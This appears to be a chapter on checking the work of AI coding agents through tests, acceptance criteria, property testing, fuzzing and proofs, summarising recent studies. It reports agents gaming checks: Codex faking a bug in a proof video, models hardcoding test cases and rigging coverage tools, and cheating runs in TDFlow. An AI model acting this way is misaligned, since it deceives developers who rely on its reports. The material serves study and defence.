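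A reviewer should check why the test failed on the old code. A test that calls a function the agent has just created will fail there regardless of the bug. The failure message should show a wrong result, such as "expected 1000, got 999". A flaky test can also make a useless fix look successful. If a test fails at random half the time, it has a one in four chance of failing before the useless fix and passing after it. Requiring five failures before and five passes after reduces this chance to about one in a thousand.

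Willison always found writing tests first tedious, but he has agents do it because he doesn't mind if they spend a few minutes on a test that doesn't work. For some projects, a failing test is more useful than a fix. The SQLite database project refuses code written by agents, but Willison (2026) notes that it accepts their bug reports if they include a test case that reproduces the problem.

### Letting the agent use the running app

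An agent with a browser and a terminal can do more than run tests. It can start the app, enter a bill and look at the result before any person does. The makers of Kiro, a coding agent, advise giving an agent every tool that a developer would use to check the same work. According to InfoQ (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that an agent's results are two to three times better when it can check its own work. Cherny makes such a tool, and his figure is an impression rather than a measurement.

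Lopopolo's team set Codex up to test the running app itself because people could no longer test changes by hand as fast as Codex produced them. Codex can start a separate copy of the app for each change, operate it through Chrome and take screenshots. It can also search the logs (records of events), metrics (measurements such as response times) and traces (records of each step in handling a request), so a developer can ask for the app to start in under 800 milliseconds and Codex can measure whether it does. For a bug fix, Codex can record one video of the failure and another of the repaired app. Lopopolo cautions that this depends on the team's own tools and may not work elsewhere without similar investment.

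Trying out a feature can reveal faults that the agent's own tests miss. After an agent had written and tested a new option for Willison's database tool, he told the agent to try the option by hand and look for unusual cases, and it found two more minor bugs. Some faults don't show on the screen, though. In *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*, Andrew Ng says he rarely asks for extensive tests of web pages, where mistakes are easy to see. He concentrates on the underlying components because he has seen a bug that corrupted a database record only in rare cases and took a long time to find.

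Recordings can also mislead. In mid-2025, Luu asked Codex to find the edit that had introduced a bug and to prove it with a video. The video showed the feature working before the edit and failing after it. Luu got a different result when trying the same steps by hand, because Codex had built a browser setup that faked the bug.

### Where checking pays during an agent's run

Checking can also begin before a change is finished. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, October 2026) studied at which points in an agent's run this is worthwhile. At a checked step, the agent proposes several next actions, such as a command or an edit, and a model picks the best one. The model chooses before the action is carried out, so its judgement doesn't replace running tests.

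A preliminary study used the model MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, with five proposals at each checked step:

| Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost compared with no checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that write the fix | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps only | 76.6% | 1.29 |

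Closing steps, where the agent declares the task finished or wraps up, made up only 4% of all steps. The danger at these steps is that the agent stops too early. The strategies differ too little in tasks solved to be ranked. The best result is five or six tasks above the baseline, but each checking strategy ran only once, and repeated runs without checking varied by about 1.4 percentage points. The strategies differ much more clearly in cost, although the 1.29 figure leaves out the cost of the model that identified the closing steps.

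Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when to check. It scores the agent's proposed action and requests alternatives only if the score is low. Checking 3.4% of steps raised the share of tasks solved from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the cost by 9%, excluding the small model's own cost. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount with a 13% increase in cost.

More checking can also make an agent perform worse. MiniMax-M2.7 solved only about 70% of the tasks when the researchers asked it for varied proposals and told it that a model would choose among them. It took fewer steps, but producing alternatives seemed to interfere with finding and fixing the problem.

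In one example, a bug report described a program that misidentified certain web addresses. A model acting as the checker had to choose between patching the program at once and first rerunning the reported cases. Given only the proposed actions, it chose a patch. When it could also see what each action would produce, it chose another patch, which overlooked addresses that already worked and had to keep working. It chose to reproduce the failure first only when it also wrote a checklist of what the fix must preserve.

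## How can acceptance tests show that a change does what was asked?

In an acceptance test, the person who asked for the change decides what the correct result is, such as which amounts should appear on the screen after the automated test presses the Split button. The test can run at any of the layers described in the previous section.

### From a request to a test

The request "split the bill fairly" is too vague to test. A team can make it testable by writing acceptance criteria, which are statements that must be true before the person who asked will accept the change. One criterion for the bill app might be "the first people named on the bill each pay one of the leftover cents".

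An example then shows what the criterion means. Many teams write examples in given-when-then form, which comes from behaviour-driven development, a practice of describing software through examples of what it should do. "Given" sets out the situation, "when" the action and "then" the expected result:

```
Given a bill of $10.01 shared by Zoe, Adam and Maya, in that order
When Zoe presses Split
Then Zoe owes $3.34, Adam owes $3.34 and Maya owes $3.33
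```

Dividing 1001 cents by 3 gives 333 with 2 left over, so Zoe and Adam, who come first, each pay a cent more. Someone who can't read code can check that the amounts add up to $10.01, see who pays the extra cents, and approve this row. If they think whoever paid the restaurant should cover the extra cents, they can say so before anyone builds anything.

The example uses a $10.01 bill because $10.00 would leave only one odd cent, and a function that charged all the odd cents to the first person would pass. With $10.01, that function charges Zoe $3.35 and fails. The names are out of alphabetical order, so a function that sorts them first also fails.

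A developer or an agent then writes code that carries out the three lines:

```python
def test_odd_cents_go_to_first_names():
    bill = create_bill(total_cents=1001, names=["Zoe", "Adam", "Maya"])
    press_split(bill)
    assert shares(bill) == {"Zoe": 334, "Adam": 334, "Maya": 333}
```

The helper functions `create_bill`, `press_split` and `shares` operate the app. The person who approved the row can't tell whether `press_split` presses the button, so someone who can read code has to check the helpers. After that, a new example needs only new data, such as a two-cent bill on which Zoe and Adam owe a cent each and Maya owes nothing.

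The developers' guide *From Wish List to Executable Constraints* recommends writing at least one test for every criterion before coding starts. If the team can't turn a criterion into a test, the criterion needs clarifying. If a test checks something that no criterion mentions, either the check is unnecessary or the criteria have a gap. For example, a test may require a $10.00 bill to be split into 334, 333 and 333 cents only once a criterion says who pays the odd cent.

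*ExecCritic* (2026), a system in which an agent writes a test for a reported bug, has a similar rule. The agent may require an exact value or order only if the bug report, the documentation or an existing test specifies it. The agent's instructions also include a warning that a test failing on the old code shows only that the code and the test disagree. A test that expects 335, 333, 333 for a $10.01 bill would fail on the function that loses cents, but the test would also be wrong.

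### Why tests come first and some stay hidden

If someone writes a test before the code exists, the expected result has to come from the request, whereas someone who has seen the code can easily copy whatever it does. Early tests also give the agent a clear target, because it can run them, see them fail and keep editing until they pass.

But an agent can cheat on tests it can see. It could write a function that returns 334, 334, 333 whenever the total is 1001 and loses the leftover cents on all other bills. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, the computer scientist John Regehr (2026) reports that he has seen language models write specific test cases into a program's logic, leave out inconvenient benchmarks and rig the tool that measures code coverage.

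A team can therefore withhold a few examples until the agent has finished. For example, if four people split a $10.03 bill, the first three should pay $2.51 and the last $2.50. The cheating function charges everyone $2.50, so it fails.

Hidden examples have to follow from criteria that the agent saw. If a hidden test checks for a message about the odd cents that nobody asked for, it will fail work that meets the request. A hidden example also loses its value once the agent sees the failure and tries again, because the agent can then fit the code to that example too.

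### Studies of agents that work from tests

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) measured how much good tests help. In their system, one agent proposes a fix, the system runs the tests, and other agents each investigate one failure and report back. On the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, it solved 94.3% of the tasks when it received the human-written tests that agents normally don't see, and 68.0% when it had to write its own.

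The study graded results with the same tests it had supplied, so the 94.3% measures how often the system could satisfy tests it already had. Three engineers inspected 800 runs on two benchmarks and found seven cases of open cheating, which the study counted as failures. On tasks where all of the system's own tests failed before the real fix and passed after it, the success rate was 93.3%. Poor tests seem to explain much of the gap, although those tasks may also have been easier.

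In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied whether running acceptance tests helps agents more than only reading them. Agents built 20 web applications, and every agent received the tests in writing. The baseline agent had no tool for running them. In the other set-ups, a testing model opened the application in a browser, followed the steps of each test and reported what went wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the baseline scored 67.8%, and the set-ups that ran the tests scored between 83.2% and 91.5%, depending on how the work was organised. Here too, the same human-written criteria guided the agents and graded them. Giving the agents half of the criteria and grading on the other half would better show whether the applications had improved in general.

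The benefit disappeared when the tester was unreliable. Qwen3.5, a weaker model, often gave the browser a faulty command and then reported the problem as a fault in the application, so the agent tried to repair working code. When Qwen3.5 tested its own applications, two of the three set-ups scored below the baseline, and the third gained a statistically insignificant 4.8 points. When Sonnet tested the applications Qwen3.5 wrote, all three set-ups scored 6.8 to 9.4 points above the baseline, and the share of test runs marked as failures fell from 56.2% to 21.3%.

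Repairs could also break features that had worked. In one set-up, the agent built the whole application and then fixed all the failures together. The test score fell between one round and the next in 7 of the 20 applications with Sonnet and in 14 with MiniMax-M3.

Telling an agent to write tests first is different from giving it tests. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, tried three set-ups on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware:

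| Set-up | Tasks solved | Existing tests broken | Patches that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 31% | 6.08% | 30.2% |
| Told to write tests first | 31% | 9.94% | 33.3% |
| Also given a map of which tests cover which files | 29% | 1.82% | 33.3% |

The instruction didn't help the model solve more tasks, and the number of broken tests rose. But four patches caused 683 of the 799 failures in the "write tests first" set-up, and with the map, the agent produced no patch for those four tasks. The share of patches that broke something hardly differed between the set-ups, and the study included no significance tests. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions crowded useful information out of the small model's limited context, so larger models may not have the same problem.

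### Turning bug reports into requirements

Most bug reports don't contain acceptance criteria. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, April 2026) cites research which found that more than 70% of reports lack essentials such as the steps to reproduce the problem or a way to confirm the fix. The paper's system is designed to fill in the missing information.

First, an agent explores the codebase and completes a requirements form with nine headings, including the steps to reproduce the problem, the actual and expected behaviour, the proposed solution, how to verify the fix and what must stay unchanged. From this form, the system produces a patch and ten test scripts, and scores the patch by the share of scripts it passes. It accepts a patch that passes all ten. Otherwise, another agent looks for places where the requirements contradict the bug report, leave something out or are ambiguous. The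 system then revises the requirements and tries again, for up to four rounds.

One report concerned how Django, a framework for building websites, handles compressed files ending in ".Z", but it omitted Python's name for that kind of compression. An agent working directly from the report guessed "Z" and wrote a faulty patch. REAgent's requirements included the correct file type, "application/x-compress", and its patch worked.

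Kuang and colleagues tested the system with two models on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. It solved between 15% and 46% of the tasks, on average about 9 percentage points more than Trae-agent, the strongest alternative. With DeepSeek-V3.2, each solved task cost $1.47, compared with $1.05 for Trae-agent.

Running tests contributed more than the form did. When a model judged the requirements by reading them instead of running tests, the share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 points. Removing the nine headings lowered it by only 3.3 points.

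Even after four rounds, only 30% to 56% of the test scripts were correct when the researchers checked them against the real fix. Such tests can still help to choose between patches, but passing them is weak evidence that a patch is right. Nobody approves REAgent's requirements, so a misunderstanding can end up in both the patch and its tests.

### Acceptance tests that already exist

Sometimes the criteria exist before the project starts, either as a conformance suite, which tests whether a program follows a published standard, or as a reference implementation, an existing program whose output counts as correct. If the bill app had a trusted web version, the team could check a new phone version by giving both the same thousand bills and comparing the outputs, although any mistake in the web version would also count as correct.

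The translation of Bun into Rust relied on existing tests in this way. Regehr describes another example, JustHTML, a Python library that reads HTML5 web pages. A coding agent built it by working through a large existing test suite. The suite checked what the library did but not how the agent organised the code, and the resulting structure was hard to develop further. The library's author had to guide the agent through a reorganisation, and later added random tests and speed tests.

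### The C compiler built by Claude agents

The most thoroughly examined case is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write one from scratch in Rust, without internet access. Each agent ran in an endless loop of claiming a task, working on it and merging the result.

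Carlini left most decisions to the agents and spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. The tests had to be nearly perfect, he writes, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. He used established compiler test suites, including the "torture" tests for GCC, a widely used free compiler. He also had the agents compile real programs. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

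This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing. The Linux kernel was harder because it is one enormous program. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC as a reference implementation. It compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault involved one of the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the test could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. Different agents could then fix different bugs. They still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

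The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, including GCC's. It built the SQLite database, the game Doom, and a version of Linux that starts on three processor families.

Carlini also listed what didn't work. On ordinary PC processors, one piece of Linux's start-up code has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so GCC compiles that piece instead. The tools that turn the compiler's output into a finished program still had bugs, and the demonstration used GCC's instead. Some projects didn't compile. Programs that did compile ran more slowly than GCC's output does with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something else. Some failures were therefore beyond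 what the model could do, rather than the result of a missing test.

Other programmers soon found faults that the tests had missed. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) recounts that within hours of the release, a user reported that the "Hello world" example in the project's own instructions didn't compile on a fresh installation of Linux. The compiler was looking for standard files in the wrong folders.

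The same article compared Claude's compiler with GCC on SQLite. SQLite gave correct results with both, but a set of queries that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC took more than two hours with Claude's compiler, about 737 times as long. Requesting optimisation did not change the compiler's output. In the article's Linux test, the compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking the compiled files into a kernel failed with more than 40,000 errors.

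Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by an experienced compiler writer, found that the compiler handled many rare features of C but accepted programs it should have rejected. For example, it allowed arithmetic on whole records of data, which C forbids. The article recommends adding existing free tests for such rules to the compiler's test suite.

The compiler also translated some valid programs wrongly. Regehr (2026) followed up on an early report that the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random generator and 5 of 101 from another, both built by his research group. He had the coding agent Codex fix the bugs as random testing found them. After 11 fixes, testing with about 200,000 programs from each generator found no more bugs. In his later essay, Regehr puts the number of such bugs at 34 and argues that the compiler wouldn't have had them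 if its agents had used these generators from the start. He also guesses that a test counting the instructions a program executes would have led to faster code.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, calls the project a milestone and is impressed that agents kept such a large system coherent. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had aimed to pass the tests rather than to find a general solution, and he doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite. Regehr's results are more encouraging on this point, since 11 repairs were enough for the compiler to handle a much wider range of programs.

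Another criticism, from a commenter in the Hacker News thread *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*, is that real projects never start with such thorough tests and such a complete specification, so the result may not apply to them. C has a detailed standard, decades of tests and several compilers to compare against, whereas somebody has to write the criteria for the bill app.

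### Are precise criteria worth writing?

Writing acceptance criteria takes time. In *Taming LLMs*, a discussion mad44 posted about Regehr's essay, one commenter wonders whether agents will need so many procedures and tools that people might as well write the code themselves. Another replies that software has always needed good checks.

The objection has some force for a small function. In the earlier example, delegating `split_bill` saved time only if instructions and checking took less than 21 minutes. If agreeing on the criteria and preparing the tests takes 12 minutes and the other instructions take 5, only 4 minutes remain for checking.

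According to an essay published by O'Reilly in July 2026, a vague request only postpones the work. Someone has to read the result, explain what they really meant, ask for changes and check again, serving as the oracle every time. A test can repeat the same check without anyone's attention. If trying the examples by hand takes 6 minutes and preparing the tests takes 12, the tests make up for their preparation time by the second run, and an agent may run them many times in one session. Some of those 12 minutes would be needed even without the tests, because a developer writing the function by hand would also have to decide who pays the odd cents.

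Rerunning a test isn't always free, however. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, browser testing used about 30% of the tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) in the set-ups with the simpler of the two agents. Teams also have to update tests when the requirements change.

The acceptance criteria also need checking, because an agent can meet them and still build the wrong thing. The essay suggests having one agent draft the smallest specification that another could safely work from. A different agent then looks for ways to meet the written criteria while violating their intent. It might notice, for instance, that the draft doesn't say the bill should be split evenly.

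How much to specify depends on the work. For a small task, the essay recommends a goal, a few examples, clear acceptance criteria and a note of what the change should not attempt. Predictable work such as converting data deserves more detail, because it is easy to test and the tests save repeated review. The bill app's conversion to cents is an example. For exploratory work, setting limits is better than fixing the outcome in advance. When agents pass work to other agents, each handover needs precise rules, or the next agent will build on the previous one's misunderstanding.

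Too much specification can also cause mistakes. An agent that receives outdated plans and criteria along with the current ones may try to follow them all. The essay therefore advises deleting descriptions that repeat what the code and tests now express, while keeping the reasons behind them. This advice comes from experience, and the essay does not measure how much specification works best.

### What acceptance tests rarely cover

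Passing acceptance tests is weak evidence that other people can maintain the code. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for a program's overall structure or for needless complexity. He once asked an agent for a small addition to a program that runs one task at a time, and the agent also built an elaborate system for coordinating simultaneous tasks.

Security is difficult to test because it mostly concerns things that should never happen. The examples for splitting a bill don't cover a stranger who opens Zoe's bill by changing a number in the web address. A team can write a test for this: given that Omar isn't on the bill, when he opens its address, then the app refuses. But someone has to think of this attack and many other possible ones. Random testing finds some security holes, but Regehr warns that it may miss others, such as misuse of encryption.

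People also leave out expectations that seem too obvious to mention. Liang and colleagues had a model write acceptance tests from short descriptions of 101 web applications. Its tests covered 88.9% of 647 tests written by people. Many of the tests it missed checked details that the descriptions didn't spell out, such as a confirmation message or whether the application had saved a change. People often forget to specify speed, too. An app that takes 40 seconds to show Maya her share still passes every example about odd cents unless someone has added a time limit.

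## What do property tests catch that chosen examples miss?

Acceptance tests cover the situations that somebody thought to write down. A property test states a general rule, such as "the shares add up to the bill", and a program generates inputs to check it. This can catch faults on inputs that neither the developer nor the agent considered, such as a one-cent bill split between two people.

### From a rule to a counterexample

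Someone has to write the rule, called the property, and a generator that produces inputs. A library then runs the code on one generated input after another until one breaks the rule or a set number have passed. If an input breaks the rule, the library shrinks this counterexample by trying simpler versions and keeping those that still fail.

Claessen and Hughes introduced this style of testing for the programming language Haskell in *QuickCheck* (2000). Their tool was about 300 lines long and tried 100 random inputs per property. David MacIver writes in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019) that he has worked to make the method mainstream since early 2015, when he released Hypothesis, a similar library for Python.

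In Hypothesis, a property test of `split_bill` might look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(total=st.integers(0, 100_000), n=st.integers(1, 20))
def test_split_bill(total, n):
    shares = split_bill(total, n)
    assert len(shares) == n
    assert sum(shares) == total
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

The `@given` line is the generator, which draws a bill of up to $1,000 and a group of 1 to 20 people. The last three lines check that there are `n` shares, that they add up to the total, and that no two differ by more than one cent.

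These rules determine the shares, except for their order. Call the smallest share s. Shares are whole cents, so everyone pays either s or s + 1. If r people pay s + 1, then r is less than n, because at least one person pays s. The shares add up to n × s + r, which has to equal the total, so s must be the quotient when the total is divided by n, and r must be the remainder. For $10.01 and three people, two must pay $3.34 and one $3.33.

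The test doesn't contain these amounts and accepts them in any order, so it won't reject a correct split if nobody has decided who pays the odd cents. If the team has decided that the first people named pay them, the test can also fix the order with a fourth rule that no share is larger than the one before it.

Suppose Hypothesis runs this test on the faulty function, which drops the remainder, and the first failing input is 73,418 cents for 17 people. The function charges each person 4,318 cents, leaving 12 cents uncharged. Hypothesis then tries smaller numbers and ends with a bill of one cent for two people, where the function returns 0 and 0, which makes the error easy for a developer to see.

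With three diners, the hand-picked test always misses the fault because 900 cents divides evenly. Two-thirds of all totals leave a remainder, so a single random total exposes the fault two times in three, and five random totals all miss it about 0.4% of the time.

### Why generators must aim

Many faults are rarer than this one. If a share q of the generated inputs triggers a fault, and the inputs are independent, the chance that k inputs reveal it is

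1 − (1 − q)^k

A property test that runs 200 random inputs has about an 87% chance of catching a fault triggered by 1% of inputs, but only an 18% chance if 0.1% trigger it. Catching the rarer fault with 95% probability takes about 3,000 inputs. That may be practical for a fast function, but for a slow test or an even rarer fault it is better to improve the generator.

Suppose a version of `split_bill` fails only when the bill has fewer cents than people. If the generator above drew its numbers evenly, about one input in 10,000 would be such a bill, and 200 inputs would have a 2% chance of including one. A generator that draws the total between zero and twice the number of people produces such bills 46% of the time, so ten inputs are nearly always enough. Hypothesis generates small and extreme values more often, which improves the odds in this case, but it has no information about which combinations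 matter in a particular app.

Generating suitable inputs works better than discarding unsuitable ones. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. Random lists are seldom sorted, and in one run QuickCheck found only 64 usable lists before reaching its limit of 1,000 attempts. In another run, all 100 tests passed, but 49 used an empty list and only 19 used a list with more than one element. A function that fails on longer lists could easily have passed. They solved the problem with a generator that produced only sorted lists.

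### Common kinds of property

| Kind | What the test requires | Example in the bill app |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Something is true of every result | The shares add up to the total |
| Round trip | Doing something and reversing it restores the original | Turning 334 cents into "$3.34" and reading it back gives 334 |
| Comparison with a model | A simpler or older program gives the same result | A slow version that deals out one cent at a time gives the same shares |
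| Relation between runs | Related inputs give results that differ in a known way | Adding one cent per person to the bill raises every share by one cent |

The last kind is useful when nobody knows the right answer for a given input, but it can miss bugs. The faulty function charges three people 333 cents each for a bill of 1000 cents and 334 cents each for a bill of 1003. It satisfies the rule in the table but loses a cent each time.

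Agents write all four kinds of property test. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 500 tests that an agent had written for ten large programs. The main check was an invariant of a single output in 47.5% of the tests, a relation between runs in 21.3%, a comparison with another implementation in 19.3% and a round trip in 3.5%. For 78% of the tests, the program's documentation stated the property.

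A good property can replace many examples. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 40 Python projects by Ravi and Coblenz, in which each property test detected about 50 times as many planted faults as the average unit test. Property tests have been less popular than ordinary tests because thinking of good properties takes effort, but agents can now do much of that work.

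### Bugs that agents found in real software

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent search 100 popular Python packages for bugs. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties that the code was supposed to have, and tested them with Hypothesis. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the test or the code was wrong, then revised the test or wrote a bug report. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

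Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. With so small a sample, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The reviewers often disagreed before settling on a joint verdict. Ranking the reports by a stricter score helped, since 18 of the 21 with top marks were valid.

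One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. A function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding errors. Another was in an Amazon library, where a function meant to split a collection into pieces returned the first piece over and over. Maintainers merged three of the four patches the researchers submitted.

The fifth report was less successful, and it shows that a rule can sound obviously right but be wrong for a particular program. The agent tested the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday and found a date function that broke it. The maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended, since it also supports an older calendar.

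Naziri and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of the same agent, now using Claude Opus 5, on much harder targets, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC and Clang compilers and the machine-learning library PyTorch. For the compilers, databases and system programs, the tests had to generate whole programs, queries or configuration files. The researchers first wrote a small harness for each of these three areas, which took about 30 minutes with a model's help.

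They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports that other people had made after the model's training data ended. Of the remaining 136, maintainers confirmed 65 and rejected three, and 68 were still awaiting a decision. Maintainers had fixed 23 of the confirmed bugs. Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or similar errors. The rest were wrong results, which a tool that watches only for crashes would miss. In the ArangoDB database, for example, replacing text inside an empty string returned nothing instead of an empty string. The test found this by comparing the database's output with that of Python's replace function, and the developers merged a fix the next day.

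The low rejection rate came after a lot of filtering. In the bug hunt, a model discarded false alarms, and the researchers then reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it, so verification also took their time. In a separate run of the agent's tests, only nine of the 30 distinct failures they examined were real bugs.

Specialised tools still found bugs that the agent's tests missed. MetaMut, a fuzzer built for compilers, found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, while the agent's tests found four, with no crashes in common. Some properties were hard to test because the program's output didn't show what it was doing. For example, the job scheduler cronie doesn't report whether it reads a configuration line as a setting or as a job. To find out, the agent wrote 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows, and then added the line. An error meant that cronie had counted the line as a setting.

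### How many planted bugs agents find

Studies of real software can count the bugs that agents find, but not the ones they miss. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries to build *PBT-Bench*. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests didn't catch and that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. The agents had to work out from the documentation what each library should do. A test counted only if it failed with the bug and passed without it.

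When prompted to write property tests, the models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Shukla and colleagues later found 88% of the same bugs with Claude Opus 5 and a different set-up.

Jing and colleagues also tried asking the agents only for a failing test. None of them used Hypothesis, and all wrote ordinary example tests. Asking for property tests instead had effects ranging from an 8 percentage point drop in the share of bugs found for Grok to a 42 point gain for Claude Opus 4.8.

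Property testing itself accounts for only part of the 42-point gain. With the open-ended prompt, Opus usually stopped after finding one bug. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. The property-testing prompt also told it to cover the whole specification, which probably explains much of the gain. A developer who wants thorough tests of any kind should therefore ask for them explicitly.

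The two kinds of test missed bugs for different reasons. In the sampled misses, tests with chosen examples had a wrong expected result 59% of the time and tried too few inputs another 32%. Property tests mostly missed bugs because of their generators. In 31% of their sampled misses, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug, and in another 31%, the generator's range didn't include those inputs.

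Using both kinds of test worked best. Sonnet's property tests found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three runs. Adding the tests Sonnet wrote under the open-ended prompt raised this to 95.1%.

These percentages apply only to bugs that suit the method. Jing and colleagues left out faults that depend on the screen, the network or the state of a database, all of which are common in real projects.

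### Properties from the request or from the code

Like any other test, a property that an agent takes from the code may copy the code's mistakes. Shukla and colleagues examined this problem in 25 applications that agents built from written product requirements. One testing agent wrote properties from the requirements before it was allowed to open the code. It then read the code to look for inputs that might break those properties, and could add more properties. A second agent saw only the code. Both used Claude Opus 5.

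The first agent found 126 likely bugs with 566 tests, and the second found 113 with 1,384. Together they found 169 different bugs, but both agents found only 70 of these.

The agent with the requirements was better at finding broken workflows. In a photo-sharing app, anyone should be able to follow a public account immediately. The agent tested this with six histories between two users, and one failed. If a user had asked to follow a private account and the account later became public, the request stayed pending, even when the user tried again. The agent that saw only the code found more problems with malformed input, such as a shop that added one item to the cart when the quantity was blank.

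In a chat app, both agents found that the interface indicated one member couldn't remove another of equal rank, although the server allowed it. The agent that had seen only the code proposed changing the server, but the requirements allowed the removal, so the interface was wrong.

The study has some limitations. Another copy of Opus 5 decided which failures were real bugs, although the researchers checked 25 of them by hand and agreed all were valid. The two agents' instructions also differed in other ways, so access to the requirements may not explain all of the difference in their results. In a preliminary experiment, an agent that took its properties only from the requirements found fewer bugs than one that took them only from the code. The method also depends on thorough requirements.

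### Fuzzers written by models

Weak generators are also a problem in everyday work. As of June 2026, Luu finds that fuzzers written by models turn up real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, but miss basic cases that even a fuzzer hastily written by a person would cover. Models are poor at working out how to vary the inputs, and when Luu tells them what to vary, they combine the variations badly. If a generator never produces the kind of input that triggers a fault, q is zero for that fault, and running more trials won't find it.

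Even so, Luu has found that, on average, fuzzing finds more bugs, sooner and with fewer false alarms, than asking a model to look for them. Having several independent agents check each reported bug reduces false alarms further.

Luu's standards come from a decade at Centaur, a processor company that wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests day and night, with roughly 80% running newly generated tests and the rest rerunning tests that had found bugs before. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. It also employed about 20 test engineers and 20 designers, and by Luu's rough estimate spent 55% of its effort on testing. Luu has since used the same approach on many kinds of software and reports that it worked every time, but this is one engineer's experience, not a controlled comparison.

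### An experiment with code that nobody read

In *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (March 2026), Lavigne asked what it would take to use agent-written code in production without reading it. After a small experiment, Lavigne no longer believed that people must always review such code, only that they must always verify it by reading, automatic checks or both.

The blog post *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026) describes an agent writing FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Property tests checked these rules on generated numbers. One test multiplied random whole numbers by 15 and checked that the result was always "FizzBuzz". A mutation tool planted faults in the code to check whether the tests detected them, and another check covered side effects,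 such as writing to files. The agent kept revising until everything passed.

Property tests and mutation testing complement each other. Suppose the agent adds a special case that returns the wrong word for 7,000,001. Random inputs will almost certainly miss it. But they will also miss any fault that the mutation tool inserts into that special case, so the mutation score falls and draws attention to the extra code.

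According to the blog post, setting up these checks still takes longer than reading the code. FizzBuzz is also an unusually favourable example, because a few short rules determine every correct answer. Short rules also suffice for `split_bill`, but not for a receipt page.

### Proofs that cover every input

A property test tries only some of the possible inputs, no matter how long it runs, while a formal proof covers them all. Someone states the property in a language such as Lean or Dafny, a person or an agent writes a proof, and a program checks that the proof is valid.

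For the correct `split_bill`, the proof is short. Dividing the total by n gives a quotient s and a remainder r smaller than n. The function returns r shares of s + 1 and n − r shares of s, which makes n shares altogether. Their sum is

r × (s + 1) + (n − r) × s = n × s + r = total

For every whole-cent total and every positive number of people, each share is s or s + 1 cents, so no two shares differ by more than a cent.

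Most proofs are much harder. One proposed measure is the verification burden, which is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with only basic checks. If an agent uses 100 tokens to write a function and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. For seL4, an operating-system kernel with a famous correctness proof, the usual estimates are 20 person-years for the proof and 4 for the program, a burden of 5. Research on agents that write proofs rarely reports this ratio, although counting the tokens would be easy.

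The ratio matters less to a developer if an agent writes the proof. A machine can check the proof with little compute, and the developer only has to read what it proves. But a later change to the code can break the proof, and the code then needs a new one.

Several projects have worked on making such proofs routine. *AxDafny* (2026) uses agents to write verified code in Dafny. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) applies reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the same goal, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) deals with code from real projects. *P³* (2026) has an agent plan the program and its proof together, because some ways of writing a program make it much easier to prove correct.

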